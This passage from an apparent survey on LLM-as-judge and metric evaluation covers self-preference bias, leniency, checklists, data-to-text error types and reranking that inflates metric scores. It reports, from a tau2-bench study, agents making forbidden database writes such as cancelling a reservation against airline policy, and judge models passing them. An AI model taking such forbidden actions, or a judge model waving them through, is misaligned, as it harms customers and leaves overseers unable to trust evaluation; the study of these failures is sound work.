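Self-preference can be measured by how often a judge prefers answers from its own model family, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a range of 10% to 25% from earlier work. This measure can overstate the bias, because the judge's family may really have written the better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem and has every judge family rate every family's answers, so that one family's verdicts can be checked against another's.

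Another approach is to give judges a task with no prose style to recognize. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. After adjustment for quality and each judge's strictness, there was a small bias against their own selections. When selections were labeled, judges gave higher scores to those labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that response style affects self-preference. Hiding system names therefore removes only part of the problem, because style can still lead a judge to favor text from related models.

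The effect doesn't always decide a ranking. As we saw, GPT-4o rated Sabiá-3's answers above its own. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, used GPT-5.4-mini to score 12 systems. On 15 exam-style cases, it scored Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly above the larger GPT-5.4 and ranked itself sixth. Five other judges produced rankings that each correlated with the first at 0.92 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that any same-provider preference is probably limited.

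That is reasonable for the broad order, but two rankings can have such a correlation and still disagree on the order of many pairs of systems. If all 12 systems swapped places with a neighbor, six pairs would reverse and the rank correlation would still be 0.96.

### Judging without the evidence

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow it, but the agent cancels anyway and ends the conversation politely. A judge reading the transcript passes the episode. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses this case to introduce a study of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk to simulated customers and change records in a database.

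Im ran two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times under four settings, with different safeguards on database changes. This produced 2,160 episodes, which Im scored by four methods:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct result.
- A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the transcript and the log of tool calls and returns pass or fail.
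- The same judge also receives the policy document.
- A rule, which uses no model, compares whether the task called for a write (a change to the database) with whether a write occurred.

When the judge without the policy scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed just 17 that the benchmark passed. A judge that passed every episode would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time and with itself 100% of the time. This judge was reliable largely because it passed almost everything, so its reliability is not evidence that its verdicts were valid.

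The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so two people labeled 120 of the episodes without seeing the automatic scores. They recorded whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to write or not was right. The table shows results on these episodes when the judges read full transcripts.

| Scoring method | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Wrong write decisions caught, of 53 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
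|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 6 to 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

In the main run, where the judge saw shortened versions of long transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 forbidden writes with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, still passed six.

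The rule got all 11 of those right because an episode counted as a forbidden write only if the agent had made a write the task didn't call for, which is what the rule checks. The middle column is a fairer test. The rule caught fewer than half of the wrong decisions there, because it doesn't check whether a write that the task did call for had the right content. Someone also has to specify in advance which tasks call for a write. Still, no judge agreed with the human labels significantly better than the rule did, on either the task or the write decision.

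Missing evidence only partly explains the judges' errors. GPT-4.1-mini had the log, which showed that the reservation was gone, and the policy, which prohibited this, yet it passed the episode. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden write but also failed 40 of the 55 correct episodes, so it had become stricter but no better at distinguishing correct episodes from incorrect ones. People also find the policy hard to apply. The two annotators, Im and a colleague from the same organization, had only fair agreement on compliance (kappa 0.31), though they agreed more on the task (0.69). The main results on task correctness and write decisions held when Im dropped every label on which the two had initially disagreed.

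These errors can affect a comparison between systems. In one setting, a second model checked each write before it went through. Im traced two retail episodes in which this checker rejected legitimate requests because its shortened record left out the order status or the customer's login. The customers didn't get what they had asked for, so the benchmark failed both episodes, but the judge passed them. A developer relying on the judge would have missed the harm the checker did in these cases.

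*OmniStepBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, found 143 positive judge scores that the record of the agent's actions did not support. Some went to agents stuck in a loop, and others to agents that had written text resembling a tool call without making one. Both errors occurred only in models running locally, so crediting them would have favored those models over ones accessed through a provider's API. The audit was also done by a model, so 143 is an estimate.

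### Leniency and bunched scores

A judge that adds half a point to every score is lenient, but it doesn't change a ranking, because the half point cancels out in ΔJ. Leniency matters when the judge passes bad outputs. If it passes a share p of the good outputs and a share f of the bad ones, and both shares are the same for S and T, then

ΔJ = (p − f) × (aS − aT)

where aS and aT are the shares of outputs that really are good. The sign is right as long as p is larger than f, but the difference shrinks. Using Im's weighted estimates for task correctness, we can calculate that the original judge passed about 97% of the good episodes and 92% of the bad ones. A real lead of 20 percentage points would then appear as less than one point.

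Because the pass rates reflect so little of the real difference between the models, a small difference in f, the rate at which the judge passes failures, is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose T succeeds on 60% of tasks and S on 40%, and the judge passes 97% of each model's successes. If it passes 90% of T's failures but 95% of S's, perhaps because S apologizes more gracefully, T's pass rate is 94.2% and S's is 95.8%.

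*Do Before You Judge* (2025) also reports that judges are better at confirming correct answers than at catching wrong ones. But some judges are harsh. In the air traffic control study, the expert's overall ratings were 0.79 points higher than the judge's, and 1.44 points higher on the replies the judge rated worst. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), judges scored 977 student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who switches judges between one system and the next could mistake the difference between the judges for a change in quality.

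The essay judges also compressed the scale, scoring the weakest fifth of the essays an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. Random error in the human scores would produce some of this pattern, but probably not all of it.

Other judges bunch their scores at the top. *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues, collected 171,155 ratings from four judges on a scale from 1 to 5. Of these, 57.5% were 5 and 89.3% were 4 or higher. This bunching can reverse a ranking even when the judge has no bias toward a style. Suppose model S always writes good answers, while model T writes outstanding answers 90% of the time and slightly flawed ones otherwise. If good and outstanding answers both get a 5 and flawed ones get a 4, S averages 5.0 and T averages 4.9, even if readers prefer T despite its occasional flaws.

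How closely scores bunch together depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 models gave mathematical solutions scores close to 10 out of 10, while GPT-OSS models used much of the scale. Changing the prompt shifted the GPT-OSS scores but hardly affected the order of the solutions. *You're Hired* (2026) describes ten candidate models that all received 9 or 9.5 out of 10 despite visible differences in quality. Its remedy was to show the judge all ten side by side and tell it to give different scores unless the answers were indistinguishable. This spreads the scores out, but a judge told to give different scores may base them on formatting.

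### What references, checklists and stronger judges repair

Judges do much better when the prompt contains the evidence. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) gave judges a reference solution and the human markers' rubric for 50 statistics questions. The scores from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, a small model, differed from the human scores by an average of 0.89 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.07 for BERTScore and 3.09 for BLEU. BLEU also ranked the answers poorly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.10 against the human scores. Its average error still exaggerates its weakness, because a metric that always scores too low can rank answers correctly.

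*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding a reference to the judge's prompt brought only modest gains unless the prompt also explained how to use it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) showed that in question answering, judges often rely on what they learned in training when the reference contradicts it. A judge given the current text of a law that changed last month could therefore still mark a correct answer wrong. A judge also can't reliably supply its own reference. In *Do Before You Judge*, judges that first answered the question themselves did better when their answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

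When a model judges an agent, the useful evidence is a record of what happened and a statement of what should have happened. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), judges checked tool-using agents against the constraints of each scenario and agreed with people more than 90% of the time. Im's judges had the transcript and sometimes the policy, but not the correct outcome for the task.

Checklists help by replacing one overall impression with many small decisions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written instructions for a skill, compared a judge with a person on 941 such decisions. The judge and the person disagreed on about 3.5%, close to the 3.3% on which two runs of the judge disagreed, and kappa was at least 0.90. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, reports 95.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on 100 runs. Agreement in both is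 far higher than for overall verdicts, but the SkillForgeBench check covered the work of only one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't show whether the judge treats different systems equally.

Stronger judges help most where answers are objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such items, Norman and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same three models scored 0.45, 0.51 and 0.49. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge's rank on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its rank on the other. Newer models aren't always better judges. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 0.61 on JudgeBench, lower than Claude Haiku 4.5 from the previous October.

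*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that stronger judges are also less sensitive to arbitrary choices in the scoring scale. The stronger judges it tested distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93.

### Three tasks where word overlap held up

Lexical scores did unexpectedly well in three studies of specialized text. The table gives Pearson correlations with human scores for single outputs.

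| Task | Outputs scored by people | BLEU | Best lexical score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 150 | 0.25 | 0.47 (ROUGE-L) | 0.26 (G-Eval) |
| German legal cases | 45 | 0.70 | 0.72 (METEOR) | 0.76 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Air traffic control | 180 | 0.02 (single words) | 0.32 (TF-IDF) | 0.71 (GPT-5.5) |

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had three models each summarize 50 pieces of code and asked two people to rate the summaries. ROUGE-L, chrF++ (a variant of chrF) and METEOR tracked the ratings better than any model judge did, but BLEU did not. The researchers suggest that many models explained the code step by step instead of summarizing it. The extra length lowers a lexical score, but the model judges had trouble recognizing it as a fault.

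The comparison was unequal because the human raters saw the reference summary and the judges did not. The judges were also 2024 models (G-Eval used GPT-4o), so the result may not hold for current ones. Even in this study, judges did much better than the best lexical score on translating code between programming languages (0.81 against 0.34) and about as well on writing code (0.69 against 0.66). Wang and colleagues don't consider lexical scores good enough for summaries either, because those scores handle paraphrase badly.

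In BenGER, Nagl and colleagues had three blind reviewers grade each of 45 solutions to legal cases. People wrote 15 of them alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. BLEU correlated at 0.70 with the average grade, close to the model judge's 0.76. German law students learn to state a rule, define its terms, apply it to the facts and conclude, citing statutes throughout, so good solutions share a lot of wording. The reviewers also graded with a rubric based on the reference solution, and the researchers note that this makes some correlation with word overlap likely for any valid grader. On the 15 solutions written by models, BLEU reached 0.70 and the judge 0.64, but 15 solutions are too few to show which tracks the grades better.

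Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge favors text that resembles the reference. They subtracted the human grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with BLEU. The correlation was −0.54, so the judge rewarded high-overlap solutions less than the reviewers did. They take this as evidence against such a bias, but the judge could also be compressing the scale, as the essay judges did. It would then score the best solutions too low, and in this task the best solutions have the most overlap. The researchers say that samples this small show the direction of an effect but not its precise size.

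In the air traffic control study, ROUGE-L and TF-IDF were the only automatic metrics that tracked the expert's and the judge's ratings. (TF-IDF measures word overlap but gives more weight to rare words, such as radio frequencies and place names.) On single replies, both metrics matched the expert much less closely than the judge did. But when Ghazanfari and colleagues ranked the nine models by average score, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the expert was 0.81, almost as high as the judge's 0.86.

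The comparison favors the judge because the expert could see the judge's scores and because the researchers selected the replies from those most similar to the real controller's, which left less variation for a similarity metric to measure. The study also used only one expert and replies from a single flight.

ROUGE-L was still misleading in one of their experiments. Adding a transcript of another flight to the prompt raised the average ROUGE-L score of eight of the nine models but hardly changed the judge's overall ratings. So the models had picked up more of the controllers' wording without giving noticeably better instructions.

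## When each instrument is right about a different quality

When system S covers more of the required content and system T is more faithful to the source, two instruments can disagree about which system is better without either being wrong. The developer then has to decide whether coverage or faithfulness matters more.

### Omissions, wrong facts and additions

Data-to-text generation is a good place to study this. A system turns facts from a database into sentences, so there is an exact list of what the text should contain. Each fact is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alder Hotel, opening year, 1987).

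With such a list, we can treat coverage as recall and faithfulness as precision, as *OpeNLGauge* (2025) does. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, turn this into a calculation by sorting facts into four groups. A fact is correct, incorrect (the text gets it wrong), omitted, or extra (it appears in the text but not in the source). Then

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

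recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

An omission lowers only recall, and an extra fact lowers only precision. An incorrect fact lowers both, because it replaces the right value with a wrong one.

Faithfulness covers two kinds of error that readers may regard very differently. One is getting a fact wrong, and the other is elaboration, or adding plausible detail that the source doesn't support but that may be true. Suppose the reference is "The Alder Hotel in Leeds has 40 rooms and opened in 1987", which states three facts.

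| Output | Error | Unigram F1 | Precision over facts | Recall over facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Alder Hotel in Leeds has 40 rooms" | Omission | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "The Alder Hotel in Leeds has 40 rooms and opened in 1978" | Wrong fact | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "The popular Alder Hotel in Leeds has 40 rooms and opened in 1987" | Addition | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Unigram F1 scores the false sentence higher than the incomplete one because getting the opening year wrong changes one word, while leaving it out removes four. If the addition were "which has long been popular with business travelers" instead of "popular", the F1 of the sentence containing it would fall to 0.75, below both the false and the incomplete sentences.

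A system can also improve on one quality by getting worse on another. The simplest way to make fewer false statements is to include less information, so *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) checked coverage separately before crediting its systems with better faithfulness.

A holistic judge, which gives one rating for the whole text, also weighs these errors against each other, but readers can't tell from the rating how much each error counted. *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step* (2025) found that judges were too harsh on minor omissions. It addressed this by putting the weights in the prompt, telling the judge to separate critical, supporting and trivial facts and not to penalize the loss of trivial ones.

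### How a checklist adds up

A yes/no checklist can score each quality separately. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces BinEval, which groups its checklist questions by quality and reports the share of yes answers for each quality and overall.

That overall score also has weights, which depend on the number of questions about each quality. Suppose there are three questions on faithfulness (does the source support every stated fact, are the names and values right, are the relations right) and one coverage question per fact. The hotel example then has six questions. The omission and the addition each fail one, so both outputs score 5/6. The wrong year can fail three, because 1978 lacks support, is a wrong value and leaves out the real opening year. But an output with five invented details fails only one question, while an output that omits five facts fails five.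 Anyone who reports only the overall score therefore penalizes multiple additions less than multiple omissions, perhaps without noticing.

Checklists work best for concrete qualities. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, which summarizes the BinEval paper, BinEval had the best average correlation with human ratings on a standard set of summaries but did worse than G-Eval on relevance, which is hard to split into separate checks. *CheckEval* (2024) reports that yes/no questions raised the average agreement between judge models by 0.45. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), however, a checklist made the small model Qwen2.5-7B agree less with people.

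### A reversal in graph-to-text generation

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared how well fine-tuned and prompted models turn graphs of one to seven triples into text. One of the fine-tuned models was T5-large, an older and much smaller model trained on each dataset's own references. The prompted models, including Nemotron-3-Ultra and Gemma-4-31B, received instructions and three worked examples.

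The researchers scored the outputs with eight reference-based metrics and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The judges saw the graph but no reference text. They used BinEval's scoring with questions the researchers wrote: the three faithfulness questions above and one coverage question per triple. The table gives the DeepSeek judge's scores, with T5-large first in each pair.

| Test set | Prompted model | BLEU | Faithfulness | Coverage |
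|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG17 | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 58.57 vs 55.51 | 0.878 vs 0.952 | 0.956 vs 0.991 |
| WebNLG17 | Gemma-4-31B | 58.57 vs 53.74 | 0.878 vs 0.974 | 0.956 vs 0.992 |
| WebNLG20 | Gemma-4-31B | 54.23 vs 54.85 | 0.882 vs 0.970 | 0.948 vs 0.992 |
| DART | Gemma-4-31B | 47.87 vs 43.95 | 0.860 vs 0.980 | 0.951 vs 0.993 |

On WebNLG17, T5-large scores higher on BLEU, but Nemotron scores higher with the GLM judge, by 0.983 to 0.925 on faithfulness and 0.996 to 0.965 on coverage. The BLEU difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test items, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (57.54 to 59.56 for T5, 54.57 to 56.42 for Nemotron). The learned metric BLEURT scores the two systems almost identically, at 0.820 for T5 and 0.821 for Nemotron.

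On WebNLG20, Gemma leads T5 on all eight reference-based metrics, so the reversal disappears for this pair. Gemma's lead in the judge's faithfulness scores hardly changed, from 0.096 on WebNLG17 to 0.088 on WebNLG20, while T5 went from leading by almost five BLEU points to trailing slightly. Two other prompted models, GPT-5 mini and Granite-4.2, still trail T5 in BLEU on WebNLG20, although both judges rate them higher. The reversal between Gemma and T5 returns on DART, but DART includes data from WebNLG17, so this isn't independent confirmation.

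The difference in coverage between T5 and Nemotron also depends on graph size. By the DeepSeek judge's count, T5 left out at least one triple in 3% of its outputs for graphs of one or two triples and in 27% for graphs of four or more. Nemotron's share, calculated from the published rates, rose from under 1% to about 6%. A test set of mostly single facts would therefore have hidden most of the difference.

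### What people found in 110 pairs of outputs

To find out what the judges' scores measured, one researcher answered the same questions for T5's and Nemotron's outputs on 110 WebNLG17 graphs. A second researcher then reviewed every failure the first had recorded and every output a judge had flagged but the first had passed. The table counts outputs, and one output can appear in more than one row.

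| Error | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted name or value, or contradicted relation | 10 | 0 |
| At least one omitted fact | 11 | 1 |
| Unsupported addition | 3 | 9 |
| Any faithfulness failure | 14 | 9 |

(The 10 corruptions and contradictions and the three additions account for only 13 of T5's 14 faithfulness failures. Priyanka and colleagues don't explain the remaining one.)

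Chance could easily explain the difference between 14 and 9 failures (p = 0.36). The systems differ instead in the kind of error they made. T5 got some facts wrong and left others out, whereas Nemotron's faithfulness failures were all additions.

The judges caught most of T5's errors. DeepSeek detected all ten corruptions and contradictions, and GLM detected eight. Of the 12 outputs with an omission, DeepSeek found 11 and GLM found 10, and they identified the same missing triples as the annotator. But the judges flagged only one of the 12 additions. DeepSeek marked six Nemotron outputs as unfaithful and was right about one, which gives a kappa of 0.07, barely better than chance. Priyanka and colleagues point out that the judges' faithfulness scores are really rates of corruption and contradiction.

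BLEU didn't measure additions well either. Nemotron had additions in six more outputs than T5, or about 5% of the sample. Even if each addition made up a fifth of its output, the extra words would be only about 1% of Nemotron's text, yet its BLEU score was 5% lower than T5's. Additions also lower BLEU by interrupting matching runs of words, but most of T5's lead must come from somewhere else, probably from having learned the references' phrasing. T5 did have a real advantage in adding less, but neither BLEU nor the judges provided good evidence of it.

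This check has several weaknesses. Only one person did the initial annotation. The second researcher could read the judges' explanations while reviewing, which may have biased the final labels toward the judges' verdicts. Errors that the annotator and both judges missed were never reviewed, so the judges' real detection rates may be lower. Nemotron was the only prompted system in the check, so the other prompted models may add more or less than it does.

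The count of additions is the least certain. When people labeled whether texts added information in a set of restaurant descriptions that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues used, their Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa, was 0.104. A second annotator might well have found six or 20 additions in Priyanka and colleagues' sample.

### Why judges miss different errors

Judges can also have the opposite blind spot and miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on 495 pairs of notes of the kind that AI scribes draft from medical consultations. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one known error. Depending on the design, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.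 *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar imbalance in models that reviewed answer keys. The models caught 71% to 86% of the planted wrong entries, but only 10% to 15% of the missing ones.

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. If the prompt asks whether anything is missing, the judge first has to work out what should be there. Priyanka and colleagues' judges didn't have this problem because the prompt listed the triples, so they only had to look for each one. But to find additions, they had to pick the claims out of the text themselves. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for their results. When they prompted GPT-5.1 to list the errors in texts based on WebNLG, it had an F1 of 82% for omitted facts and 78% for incorrect ones, but 18% for extra ones.

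The 18% somewhat overstates the difficulty, because an answer counted as correct only if the subject, relation and object all matched the stored triple exactly. For an extra fact, the model had to guess how the researchers had named the relation. Small models fine-tuned on the same kind of synthetic errors reached up to 82%.

This explanation is incomplete, because Fox and colleagues' judges detected additions without a list of claims. Those additions were errors planted in medical notes, and the test was whether the judge scored the flawed note below its clean copy. Nemotron's additions were plausible, and the judge had to flag them without a clean copy. Both differences would make Nemotron's additions harder to detect.

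The next table compares the two studies' results with what a lexical score does. The holistic results are from Fox and colleagues, who didn't test lexical scores, and the checklist results are from Priyanka and colleagues.

| Error | Lexical score | Holistic judge | Checklist with a list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Barely, if it changes one word | Usually (79% to 94%, with additions) | Usually (8 or 10 of 10) |
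| Omission | Yes, in proportion to its length | Barely (50% to 63%) | Usually (10 or 11 of 12) |
| Addition | Only if it is long | Usually (79% to 94%, with wrong facts) | Rarely (1 of 12) |

The percentages and the counts aren't comparable, because picking the worse of two notes is easier than flagging an error in a single text. An omission lowers a lexical score only by removing matching words, and a correct paraphrase can remove just as many. Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, compared 29 metrics with human ratings of whether a text correctly represents its triples. On two sets of 100 outputs, BLEU's correlations with the ratings were 0.23 and 0.40, while three judge models combined had correlations of 0.64 and 0.72. BLEU compared each output with the triples in this test, so it might do better with reference texts.

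Changing a judge's prompt can improve its detection of one kind of error while worsening its detection of others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested a judge on flawed reasoning and found that it detected between 31% and 90% of omissions depending on the prompt, while its detection of contradictions and invented content stayed above 75%. The prompt that targeted omissions caught the most of them, but it also increased the false alarm rate on clean texts from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at detecting the other two errors.

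A judge detects omissions better when it works from a list of facts. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts from each consultation and check the note for them one at a time. When a single prompt covered both steps, the judge flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the clean ones. A pipeline of separate steps flagged 25% and 3%. Both versions missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The equivalent for additions is to split the output into separate claims and check each one against the source.

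### What each error costs

With the errors counted by kind, we can calculate which system is cheaper to live with. Let a corruption or contradiction cost 1, an omission also cost 1, and an addition cost w. Over the 110 graphs, the totals are

T5-large: 10 + 11 + 3w = 21 + 3w

Nemotron: 0 + 1 + 9w = 1 + 9w

Nemotron has the lower total when 6w is less than 20, so it is the better choice unless an addition is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong or missing fact. In a museum guide, a plausible extra adjective probably does far less harm than a wrong date. In a description of a financial product, an invented benefit could do more harm than several missing details.

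The counts are small, and omissions and wrong facts needn't be equally serious. The following table shows how much the break-even value of w changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Nemotron is better if w is below |
|---|---|
| Counts and weights as above | 3.3 |
| T5's unexplained failure is a wrong fact | 3.5 |
| T5's unexplained failure is an addition | 4.0 |
| Omissions cost nothing | 1.7 |
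| Omissions cost 2 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron has three more additions and T5 one fewer | 2.0 |
| Nemotron has three fewer additions and T5 one more | 10.0 |
| Only the errors that the DeepSeek judge correctly flagged | 19.0 |

If a developer considers additions no worse than wrong facts, Nemotron wins in every row and the developer doesn't need better counts. If additions are three or four times as bad, the result depends on a handful of outputs, and 110 graphs are too few to settle it. The counts in the last row come from a judge, DeepSeek, which missed almost all the additions. With those counts, the calculation would favor Nemotron even for a company that considered an addition ten times as bad as a wrong fact.

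Some reversals don't need weights. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) compared fine-tuned BART with prompted Llama 3.3 70B on WebNLG. BART scored higher on BLEU, 0.435 to 0.362. Six experts then checked each system's outputs for 100 inputs.

| Error | BART | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucination, such as a misspelled name | 22% | 7% |
| Unsupported fact | 40% | 5% |
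| Omission | 25% | 6% |
| Disfluency | 20% | 22% |

Llama made fewer content errors of every kind, so it comes out ahead however those errors are weighted. Only someone who cared almost exclusively about fluency could prefer BART, and the gap in fluency is only two outputs in a hundred. The lexical score was faulty here, although the reversal looks like the one between T5 and Nemotron. On the test topics that BART had not trained on, Llama also had the higher BLEU score, 0.333 to 0.305.

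It also helps if the judge doesn't set the weights. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared judges that rated answers on a five-point scale with judges that only named the type of error, which a fixed table then converted into a score. The researchers used the scores to choose between rules for selecting answers, in 48 combinations of rules and answer groups. With the five-point scale, the judge's systematic error went against the human preference in 29 combinations for one judge model and 21 for the other. With the fixed table, this happened in four combinations for each model.

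A developer who combines several qualities into one score can also publish the weight given to each. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) combines comprehensiveness, hallucination, omission and consistency in a formula with stated weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own.

### Whether one overall rating would do

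One could object that developers don't need to score coverage and faithfulness separately and then weight them. Readers don't experience the two separately. They find a text good or bad, and a developer could simply ask them which system's texts they prefer. Their answers would already include the right weights, along with qualities that no checklist mentions, whereas the weights a developer assigns are often guesses. Judges also agree with people more closely on overall quality than on single criteria, as we saw.

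The objection holds when one system is better on every quality. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) had people rate English outputs separately for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency on a seven-point scale. Across all the test sets, the system SaarLST had the highest average on each of the four, so it would rank first under any weighting of them.

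Other pairs in the same evaluation had no such clear order. On data similar to WebNLG, RDFpyrealb, a system built entirely from handwritten rules, scored 5.72 for avoiding omissions, while a system that used GPT-4 scored 5.33. For fluency, they scored 4.81 and 6.12 respectively. An overall rating would put one of them first without showing whether it ranked higher for completeness or for fluency.

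Readers also can't weigh errors they don't notice. If they see only the finished text, they can't tell that a fact is missing, and a plausible addition may even make the text seem better. Showing them the source helps, but the quality of the writing may still influence how they rate accuracy. Model judges ranked RDFpyrealb higher for accuracy than people did, and Sedoc and colleagues suggest that its clumsy sentences may have lowered people's accuracy ratings. The judges could equally have been too generous, and these ratings can't show which group was right.

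Different readers also have different priorities. A hotel's lawyer might object most to the word "popular", while a guest would care more about the number of rooms. If the developer averages their ratings, the weight of each priority depends on how many lawyers and how many guests took part.

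## When a system was tuned toward one of the instruments

Developers use metrics and judges to build systems as well as to compare them. If they evaluate a system with the same instrument they used to build it, its score can rise much more than its quality. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a paper on machine translation, calls this problem metric interference. An instrument that wasn't used to build the system may show a smaller gain or rank a competing system higher.

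### Where the extra score comes from

Developers can tune a system toward an instrument in several ways. In reinforcement learning, they use the instrument's scores as the reward that the model learns to increase. In data filtering, they keep only the training examples that it rates highly. In reranking, the finished system writes several candidates for each input and returns the one with the highest score.

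Reranking is the easiest to analyze. Let a candidate's score be s = q + e, where q is its quality and e is the instrument's error on that candidate. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the score, so on average 1.25 of this gain is quality and 1.25 is error.

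For a candidate picked at random, the error averages zero over a large test set. On every input, reranking favors candidates with positive errors, so random error becomes a persistent bias (b in the earlier notation).

If a second instrument scores the chosen outputs, and its errors are the same size as the first instrument's and have a correlation of ρ with them, the expected gain in its scores is 1.25 + 1.25ρ for 16 candidates.

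| Candidates per input | Gain on the instrument that chose | Real gain (ρ = 0) | Gain on a second instrument with ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.49 |

An instrument with independent errors shows only the real gain. The gap between the two instruments' gains is 1.25(1 − ρ), so under these assumptions a large gap means much of the first instrument's gain is false. A small gap is harder to interpret, because two instruments with the same errors show the same false gain.

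The even split between quality and error comes from the numbers we chose. In general, the fraction of the gain that is real equals the fraction of the variance in scores, among candidates for the same input, that comes from quality. That fraction can be tiny even for a metric that easily separates good systems from bad ones.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) measured how well instruments rank good candidates. For each of 198 English texts, they drew eight Chinese translations by different systems and compared each instrument's ranking with human scores. Kendall's τ was 0.05 for the best learned metric and 0.22 for Gemini 3.5 Flash as a pairwise judge. If scores and quality are roughly normal, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.08 and 0.35. Keeping the translation that the metric ranked highest of the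 eight would then raise the metric score by 1.42 standard deviations but quality by 0.12. Keeping the one that the judge ranked highest would raise quality by 0.49 standard deviations.

In the same paper, reranking with CometKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference, improved translations. But the researchers measured that improvement with COMET and MetricX, two other learned metrics, so some of it could be error that the metrics share. For their competition entry, they instead had the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose among 16 candidates for each text, half of them its own and half from GPT-5.4. By the argument above, anyone who evaluates this entry with Gemini 3.5 Flash will overrate it.

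### Candidates in the wrong language

Real errors aren't always normally distributed. An instrument may make a few very large ones, and reranking tends to select the candidates it misjudged that badly. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *In the Blind*. They needed reference translations for the 2026 WMT competition, so they had seven models produce up to 26 candidates for each of 3,277 documents and kept the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX and CometKiwi.

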